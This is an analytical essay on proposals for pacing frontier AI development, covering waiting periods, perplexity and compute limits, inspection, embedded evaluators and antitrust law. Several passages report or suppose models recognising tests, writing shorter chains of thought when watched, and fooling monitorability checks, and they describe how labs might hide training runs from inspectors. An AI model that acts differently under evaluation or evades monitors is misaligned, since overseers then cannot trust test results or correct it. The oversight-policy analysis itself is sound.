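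The speed limit is the most specific of the five. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activity. At one extreme, labs have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips do arithmetic more efficiently. At the other, a model might build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human taking part or understanding the work. He wants a principled way to draw a line between these, and suggests a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a lab could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

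One advantage of a wait is that nobody has to measure how much an AI contributed to a particular experiment, because the new model does no capability research during the wait. Researchers keep using the older models in the meantime.

Waiting periods would delay AI progress by less than their combined length. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the capabilities he fears. Six 90-day waits would total 540 days, but research would continue during each wait with weaker AI help. Lifland estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumed that the wait began in January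 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous.

That second assumption may well fail, because Amodei's wait applies only to models that are significantly more capable. Suppose the law counted a 10% rise on some index as significant. A lab could make six successive improvements of 9% each and end with a model that scores 68% higher than the original, without ever having to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait instead of with its immediate predecessor.

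The pacing principle is closer to an ordinary threshold. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it would allow the authorities to block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the whole proposal as more detailed, with more explicit limits, than proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. An official applying the principle would still need to know which capabilities count, what level is too high, and how much safety must improve to match a given gain in hacking ability.

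Mowshowitz agrees with requiring risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one framework to satisfy California's AI safety law, SB 53, alongside the scaling policy it had for its own purposes. Lifland accepts that disputes over blocking a model are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He would still rather give the government that power than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

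### OpenAI's moving limit

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It says common industry standards should limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and should require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

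The limit relative to people would apply even if researchers solved alignment. Altman and Brockman argue that people might still be unable to control a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as confidence in safety techniques grew and as people became more capable. Amodei's principles include no such limit, since he would let capability rise as far as safety kept up.

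People and models have no common scale of intelligence. A model can be far better than any human at one task and worse than a new employee at another, so "twice as intelligent as people" has no clear meaning. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. He expects monitoring and alignment to be the near-term limits on progress.

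For the first threshold, OpenAI therefore wants developers to show how well they can follow what a model is doing and why (its "monitorability"). It chose this measure because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A lab could test this more readily than "relative to people". For instance, it could instruct a model to misbehave in some trials and count how often its monitors detected the misbehaviour.

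OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Pachocki argued for this on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

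A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A confident correct prediction produces a loss near zero, and a surprise produces a large one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

An average loss of 2.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) gives a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.9 nats gives a perplexity of 6.7. Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is the average loss. The table converts his figures, assuming he used natural logarithms.

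| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A model OpenAI tried on open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Pachocki's next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The scores are low partly because the test text is OpenAI's own codebase, and code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

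Pachocki thinks new abilities come mainly from pretraining, while later training brings out what is already there. Ordinary benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right, but researchers have relied on perplexity since before GPT-2. After watching a model settle one long-standing mathematical question after another, he fears that AI could make many pretraining discoveries in similarly quick succession as soon as 2027, and he thinks safety research probably wouldn't keep pace.

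Pachocki therefore proposes that labs agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The rules for when to pause and when to resume would then take the same basic form at every lab. But he did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

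A perplexity limit would also restrict something nobody fully understands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki says much the same. He treats this as a reason for caution, because a falling score is a sign that new capabilities may be coming, even though testers can't learn from it what to look for.

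### Why one lab's score can't be set beside another's

Labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two labs' models predict the same 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 600 nats. The first lab divides the text into 250 tokens, so its average loss per token is 2.4 and its perplexity is 11.0. The second divides it into 200 tokens, so its average loss is 3.0 and its perplexity is 20.1. A perplexity limit of 15 would stop only one of the labs.

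Dividing by bytes instead removes the problem, because both labs agree on how many bytes the text contains. Dividing 600 nats by ln 2, or about 0.693, gives 866 bits. The text is 1,000 bytes long, so both models score 0.87 bits per byte.

Microsoft has already compared one of its models directly with another company's. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that the base version of MAI-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The figures are comparable because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer (the software that splits text into units) and OpenAI gave Microsoft permission to use the test set. Suleyman called this a special case and expects that labs will generally need to use bits per byte and different test data.

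A bits-per-byte score still depends on which text is used for the test. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, but it won't necessarily be better at biology. A lab might also train on material close to the test, by accident or on purpose. If the score decides whether a lab may continue, the lab could leave relevant data out of pretraining to make its model look weaker, then add the data later. Testing on fresh text from many subjects, which no lab has seen, would make the score harder to distort.

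Reasoning is a bigger omission, because it can greatly improve a model's answers without lowering the underlying model's perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although a change of tokenizer may have distorted the comparison. OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. If labs had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, the limit might have stopped GPT-4.5, a larger model, and allowed nearly everything else.

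Pachocki acknowledges these problems, and adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Even a perfect model couldn't fully predict what comes next in a text, so some loss is unavoidable. Suppose the unavoidable loss on OpenAI's test is 0.60. Going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of it. The two improvements look the same on the graph, so evenly spaced limits could allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

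Mowshowitz suggests that every lab start by publishing its own trend, even if outsiders can't compare the scores at first. He says Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests but hasn't named a concrete alternative measure. The company may have a legal reason for not naming one, since restrictions following its stock-market listing last until 14 December.

### Counting compute and testing for danger

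Of the rival measures, compute is the easiest to count. A common approximation for the arithmetic in a pretraining run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it reads. A model with one trillion such parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The lab knows this before the run begins, whereas it learns a model's perplexity only during training and its full abilities only afterwards. A compute cap can therefore prevent a dangerous model, and a test can only discover one.

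Past arms treaties also limited things that the other side could count. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, contrasts the missiles that satellites counted under the Cold War's SALT agreements with the rate at which an AI improves itself, which no one has built a tool to measure.

Compute is a poor guide to capability, however, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less of it. If they halve the compute needed for a given result every year, then after three years a fixed cap will allow results that would originally have needed eight times as much compute. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, wrote that perplexity seemed a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

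Lifland prefers a broader cap, on all the compute a lab uses for AI research and development. It would cover the experiments that produce more efficient methods as well as the final training run, which took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. He prefers this cap to blocking models at capability thresholds, though it would slow harmless research along with dangerous research. The labs would also have to agree which chips were being used for research, since Anthropic, for example, uses the same pool for research and for serving customers.

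Dangerous-capability tests come closest to measuring what people fear, such as whether a model can break into a power company. They also reflect gains from post-training and reasoning. But the result can depend heavily on how the testers run them. Suppose a lab must stop if its model completes at least half of 40 hacking tasks, and the model's true success rate is 55%. The model will complete fewer than 20 tasks by chance about 21% of the time. If the lab may run the test three times and report the lowest score, it has about an even chance of avoiding a stop. So the labs would have to agree on the threshold, the number of tasks and attempts, and the tools and computing time the model gets.

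A capable model may also behave differently when it detects a test. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote a much shorter one. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An agreement would have to specify in advance whether an inconclusive test counts as a pass. Treating it as a failure would be safer, but the labs might then be unable to resume until somebody invented a better test.

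The policy institute IFP suggests setting thresholds for the automation of AI research. Careful analysis would identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and companies that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to reallocate resources. The thresholds would directly target recursive self-improvement, but Anthropic's own measure of it still depends on AI models grading the company's internal records.

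### One model under three designs

Suppose the labs have filled in the missing numbers, setting the first log-perplexity limit at 0.70 and the hacking threshold at 20%. Lab A starts a large pretraining run in January 2027. The model's log-perplexity falls below 0.70 on 1 February, and training ends on 1 March. Ten days later, testers find that the model can break into well-defended networks in 30% of attempts. Lab B is a month behind with a similar model, and Lab C is further back.

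Under coordinated pausing, Lab A stops on 11 March and warns the others. Lab B stops training its similar model, and Lab C has to decide whether its smaller model counts as related. Researchers study the hacking ability, and Lab A adds safeguards until it meets the agreed standard. It is harder to decide when Lab B can resume, because its model hasn't failed any tests. If B can resume as soon as its own model passes, it may overtake A, which would discourage labs from giving warnings. If B has to wait for A's safeguards, A can hold up a competitor by working slowly. The agreement might instead set a maximum wait for labs whose own models pass.

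Under Amodei's principles, Lab A has assessed the risks of the run before starting it. Licensed testers report the hacking ability to the government, which may block the model. If it doesn't, Lab A still can't use the model for capability research until 30 April with a 60-day wait, or 30 May with a 90-day one. A's wait doesn't apply to Labs B and C, which can keep using their existing models as they like and will face their own waits only when they finish comparable models. A's wait ends on the set date even if nobody has fixed the problem, unless the agency extends it or blocks the model. While the agency decides, Lab A will probably argue that its rivals are catching up.

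OpenAI's design would stop the model earliest, on 1 February, before it finished training or anyone knew it could hack. To continue, Lab A would have to show that it could monitor the model well enough. Suppose the standard is to catch 95% of planted misbehaviour, and A's monitors catch 96%. If the model recognised the exercise and behaved more openly than usual, that result would overstate how well the monitors work, and OpenAI hasn't proposed a judge who could reject it. Lab A could also stop pretraining at 0.71 and use reinforcement learning to produce the same hacking ability. The model would then never reach the perplexity limit, so only the "other evaluations" could stop it.

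| | Coordinated pausing | Amodei's principles | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Related research at every participating lab | Use of the new model in capability research; training or deployment if the government blocks it | Progress past the next threshold |
| Trigger | A failed dangerous-capability test | Significantly greater capability, or unacceptable risk | Perplexity and other evaluations |
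| Condition for resuming | Agreed safety thresholds | 60 to 90 days pass; after a block, better safeguards | Proof of sufficient safeguards, starting with monitorability |
| Who judges | The labs, a shared auditor or the state | A government agency | Unspecified |
| Main gap | When labs that passed may resume | The wait can end with the fault unfixed | No judge, and perplexity misses later training |

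The labs could combine parts of these approaches. They could use compute and perplexity to identify early on when a model needs testing, have a shared auditor run the tests, and set a minimum wait so the auditor has time to do it properly.

The labs would still have to choose the numbers, and each already knows roughly where its own models stand. A limit of 0.70 would stop OpenAI long before Microsoft, whose best published score is 0.819, and Microsoft could catch up while OpenAI was paused. A waiting period would cut into the leader's advantage less, because every lab would have to wait in turn. A fixed limit would be easier to agree on while all the labs were still some way from it, but going by Pachocki's figures, OpenAI may not be far from 0.70 now.

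## Checking that the others comply

Suppose OpenAI and Google agreed not to take any model past a log-perplexity of 0.70. Neither could tell from outside whether the other had complied, and a lab that stopped alone would lose weeks. Inspectors would have to know what to look for, but they wouldn't have to catch every violation. In the earlier worked example, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught passed one in three.

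### What leaves a trace

The most important things to check are when a lab starts a large training run, how big the run is, whether staff are already using a new model, and whether researchers have found a way to get the same ability from less compute.

A large training run is the easiest kind of work to notice. With cooling, 100,000 chips draw roughly 140 megawatts. The electricity company, the chip supplier and the builders all know about the site, and satellites can photograph it. Knowing about the site doesn't reveal what the chips are computing, but their power use gives some clues. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, whereas the power used to serve customers varies with the time of day. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when they serve customers.

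| What inspectors want to know | Traces outside the lab | Traces inside it | How a lab might hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a large run | Power use, chip deliveries | Job schedules, network traffic | Call it an experiment, or split it between sites |
| Size of the run | Only an upper limit, from chips and power | Chip logs, saved copies of the model | Understate how well the chips were working |
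| Internal use of a new model | Almost none | Access records, logs of requests | Rename the model, or label capability research as safety work |
| More efficient methods | Almost none before a better model appears | Code, test results, research notes | Tell few people and keep the experiments small |

Even the start of a training run needs a definition. Anthropic is continuing small-scale research while it postpones its next pretraining run, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). An inspector who found a job running on a few thousand chips in December would have to decide whether it was a trial or the pretraining run itself. Labs could avoid disputes over this by counting any job as a large run once it passes an agreed number of operations.

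Better methods are the hardest thing to detect from outside a lab. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses what Anthropic wrote in February about automating its own research. The evidence came largely from private test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey. A rival would have learned none of this from satellite photographs and electricity bills.

### Counting compute

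Compute accounting compares the arithmetic that a lab's chips could have done with the uses the lab declares. The calculation needs the number of chips, their top speed, the time, and their utilisation, which is the share of the top speed they actually reach. For 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation, a day's work is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations

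Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so this site could repeat the run in about six days.

The table assumes that inspectors arrive at random, once every 30 days on average, and see only what the chips are doing at that moment.

| Size of run (operations) | Days on 100,000 chips | Chance that a visit falls during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 6 | 18% |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 35 | 69% |
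| 10^27 | 289 | Almost 100% |

Inspectors would have to visit about every two weeks to have a one-in-three chance of catching the smallest run. If the lab had 500,000 chips, the run would take 28 hours, and inspectors would have to visit about every three days for the same chance. If the lab knew the dates in advance, it could train between visits.

Permanent records would make compliance much easier to check. If every chip kept a log that the lab couldn't alter, an inspector who came once a quarter could still find a six-day run from the first week. But the lab might have used the model for nearly three months by then. Inspectors should therefore read the logs often enough to catch a violation before the lab can gain a useful lead from it, which probably means every week or two.

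Compute accounting is also never exact. Suppose the lab in the example reports 35% utilisation when its chips actually reach 40%. It could hide 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, and a GPT-4-sized run in 46 days. Hiding a run of 10^27 operations this way would take more than six years. Compute accounting is therefore good at finding the largest runs, but it becomes less useful as researchers learn to do more with smaller ones.

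### Records that are hard to fake

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a lab's account of how it trained a model. Each chip would occasionally store a short code, or fingerprint, computed from the parameters of the model it was training. The lab would keep its training data and copies of the model saved during training. An inspector would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, ask the lab which training runs they came from, and repeat short sections of those runs. If the lab had invented a harmless history, the repeated sections wouldn't lead from one saved copy to the next.

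The inspector needs only a fairly small sample. If a lab secretly used 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, 44 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If it secretly used 1,000, the inspector would need 459 checks for the same chance, but the lab would need 19 months to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's.

This works only for chips the inspector knows about, so someone also has to track where chips go after they leave the factory. Tracking them is easier because few companies make advanced AI chips. Google and Amazon also know how many chips they provide to Anthropic, but they compete with Anthropic, so they would have a conflict of interest in reporting the number.

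*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Heim and colleagues, RAND, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways governments might check each other's compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If each approach missed half of all violations and their failures were unrelated, only one violation in 64 would escape all six. But much of the hardware doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it, so labs that wanted to check each other next year would have to rely mainly on people.

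### Evaluators inside the labs

In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making any promise to pace development verifiable. These evaluators would be outsiders with access like an employee's, and he wants them to assess how a lab trains its models as well as the finished models.

His precedent is US banking. Regulators station examiners inside the biggest banks to read internal reports and question staff. Anthropic argues that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators need people inside to notice dangerous bets early, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. Banks can't choose their examiners, who have the legal power to demand documents and order changes, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, who can do little more than publish. Legal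 powers also help only if supervisors use them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors should have acted more forcefully.

Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

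Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. The restriction on architecture matters for an agreement about training runs because METR needs some architectural details to use the usual formula for a run's compute. Without them, it might have to rely on chip logs. Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

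The labs have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

Evaluators and labs have argued most about publication. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic had become more open during the negotiations. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR also promised to disclose the limits on its work.

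These are better terms than METR had for some earlier work. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. For a joint risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

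Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said the six would spend most of their capacity just keeping up with internal documents, whereas large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. His firm sells security services, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his view. Its three outside researchers had six days on site in total and delegated much of the reading to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the researchers later said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

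### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) confirms that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. These are each company's forecasts, not a $2 billion contract or the fee Anthropic will pay.

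Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. They wanted evaluators that frontier labs don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those labs, and that don't accept payment tied to their findings.

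Accenture does not clearly meet the second condition, because it also helps companies deploy Claude under a commercial partnership that it and Anthropic expanded in December 2025. Its evaluators may still be honest, but a very critical report could harm another part of the company. The arrangement also fits poorly with Anthropic's own requirement, as Clubic describes it, that evaluators not depend on the lab financially.

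METR is more independent financially. According to its *Featured Research*, it doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though labs give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That answers the concern about money, but people can also go easy on former colleagues or on a lab whose views they share. The best evidence for METR's independence would be a finding that seriously inconvenienced Anthropic.

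Having someone other than the lab assign evaluators would help more than any rule about fees. In June, Anthropic proposed a law requiring frontier developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). According to The Decoder, the proposal included a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that labs couldn't shop around for the most lenient one. Until such a law exists, every lab can choose its own evaluator.

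### OpenAI's narrower version

On 16 November, two months after Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessors would receive internal resources such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on the task.

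| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | One run; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, isn't settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
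| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That last gap matters most to a rival, because an assessor such as Apollo could discover that a model hides its intentions and still have no reason to ask whether OpenAI had started a forbidden training run.

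Apollo's publication rules show how hard it would be to report a violation that staff revealed in conversation. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A rival would then know there was a dispute, but not whether anyone had broken the agreement.

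Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI often approves individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to check its tone against other accounts, but its description of the access limits agrees with Mowshowitz's. Mikita Balesni, who recently left OpenAI, says he asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer.

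OpenAI replies that assessors need deep access, that it must also protect security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no standard way of doing both. It calls this a first phase and plans longer engagements. Transluce, for instance, may return early in 2027 for about eight weeks with broader access. These are fair reasons to start with a pilot, but Altman promised continuing access like an employee's, which OpenAI hasn't delivered. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer, apart from the architecture and the small size of the team.

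An agreement would also need someone to compare the labs. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but its team inside Anthropic is kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets but would also stop the team from telling anyone if OpenAI's training run looked larger than Anthropic's. The labs could solve this by asking each evaluator a few fixed questions, such as whether any run had passed the agreed limit, and letting it give the other labs yes-or-no answers without the evidence.

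### Staff who report violations

Employees can see violations that leave no trace outside the company. A researcher who uses a new model on the third day of a 14-day wait knows that the lab has broken the rule, even if the lab calls the work safety research.

A violation is harder to hide when more people know about it. If 200 people knew and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 87%. With 20 people it falls to 18%. A secret pretraining run would probably involve hundreds of people, while a new algorithm might involve a handful. In practice, their decisions wouldn't be fully independent, because everyone would see what happened to the first person who spoke.

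OpenAI's record is discouraging here. Until May 2024, departing staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company risked losing their vested shares. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox exposed it. In autumn 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said they had improperly shared information while working with an outside safety group. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified, but other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything their managers haven't approved.

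California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at frontier developers since January 2026. It covers employees who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. A lab that secretly broke a private agreement with its rivals might not violate SB 53, so the agreement would need its own protection for staff. For example, a clause could let them speak to the evaluators about anything the agreement covers, without asking permission or having managers in the room. METR has already asked developers to allow private interviews.

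### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators of a similar reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio had made the same mistake after the same type of valve stuck, but their reactor was running at low power and wasn't seriously damaged. Nobody had clearly warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

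By the end of 1979 the US utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect its members. Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers borrowed from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant, watching the staff work, reading records and interviewing people. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

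The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, and the title describes why the utilities accepted inspection. Another accident at the worst-run plant might have turned the public against all of them. Federal law also required every reactor owner to help pay compensation for a serious accident at any reactor. The inspections exposed few commercial secrets, because most utilities had regional monopolies and sold the same product, electricity.

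Peer pressure gave the grades some force. INPO showed the utilities' chief executives one another's results at an annual private meeting, where a poor grade was embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when it set premiums, so a utility paid more to insure a badly run plant. INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that could shut a plant.

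Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant shows how much INPO needed the NRC. INPO criticised the plant for years, but the plant's managers didn't fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a severe report that blamed senior management. With the plant closed and losing money, INPO's private criticism was much harder to ignore, and the chairman and the president soon left.

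US plants had far fewer unplanned shutdowns by the end of the 1980s, though the NRC had also tightened its rules, so the improvement wasn't all due to INPO. The inspections also missed a fault at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had grown for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

AI labs have some of the same reasons to cooperate, because an accident at one could bring public anger and strict rules for all of them. But a Google engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic's training methods would take valuable knowledge back to a direct competitor. Labs would need inspectors who don't work for a competing lab, such as those at organisations like METR, which again raises the question of who pays. An inspection every two years would also be nearly useless, because a prohibited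 run can finish in a week.

INPO also helped utilities earn more money as they became safer, because a nuclear plant that avoids breakdowns runs for more of the year. It never asked them to generate less electricity. Pacing can't offer labs the same benefit, because even a lab that passed every inspection would have to sell its next model later. No US agency can yet punish a lab that fails inspection the way the NRC could punish Peach Bottom.

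## Staying within competition law

Labs that slowed down together would be agreeing to delay the sale of better models. US competition (antitrust) law is hostile to such agreements, even when the companies have good motives.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that competitors made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

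Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways. If rivals simply fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, courts condemn the agreement "per se", without asking about its effects or the reasons for it. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies then try to show that it also helped competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

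Whether a court applied the per se rule or the rule of reason could decide a case over a joint pause. Only under the rule of reason could the labs defend themselves with evidence that the pause had prevented a disaster, and the court might still not accept that defence.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and the department can also prosecute the worst agreements as crimes. State attorneys general and private customers can sue too, and a private plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss (treble damages). Because so many parties can bring cases, no single official can promise the labs that they won't face one.

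### Why safety may fail as a defence

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), two universities challenged limits on televised football games set by the NCAA, which runs American college sport. The Supreme Court said it ordinarily condemns output limits among competitors per se because they are so likely to be harmful. It made an exception for sport, since teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules. The NCAA still lost under the rule of reason, because its limits had raised prices and given viewers fewer games.

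*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a coordinated pause has the form of an output limit, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The labs could ask for an exception of their own. Courts are sometimes reluctant to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar arrangement, and a pause that starts when a model fails a danger test is unfamiliar. The comparison with sport helps the labs less, because they have been building frontier models for years without agreeing on any limits.

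Persuading a court to apply the rule of reason might not be enough to save an agreement between labs. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so an industry couldn't defend an agreement by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

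The labs' case for a pause is uncomfortably similar to the engineering association's. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to the labs, because the dangers are catastrophic and would mostly harm people who aren't party to any sale. But people who cross a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either, and that didn't help the association. The labs would do better to emphasise how much larger the possible harm is, though a judge might not consider this relevant.

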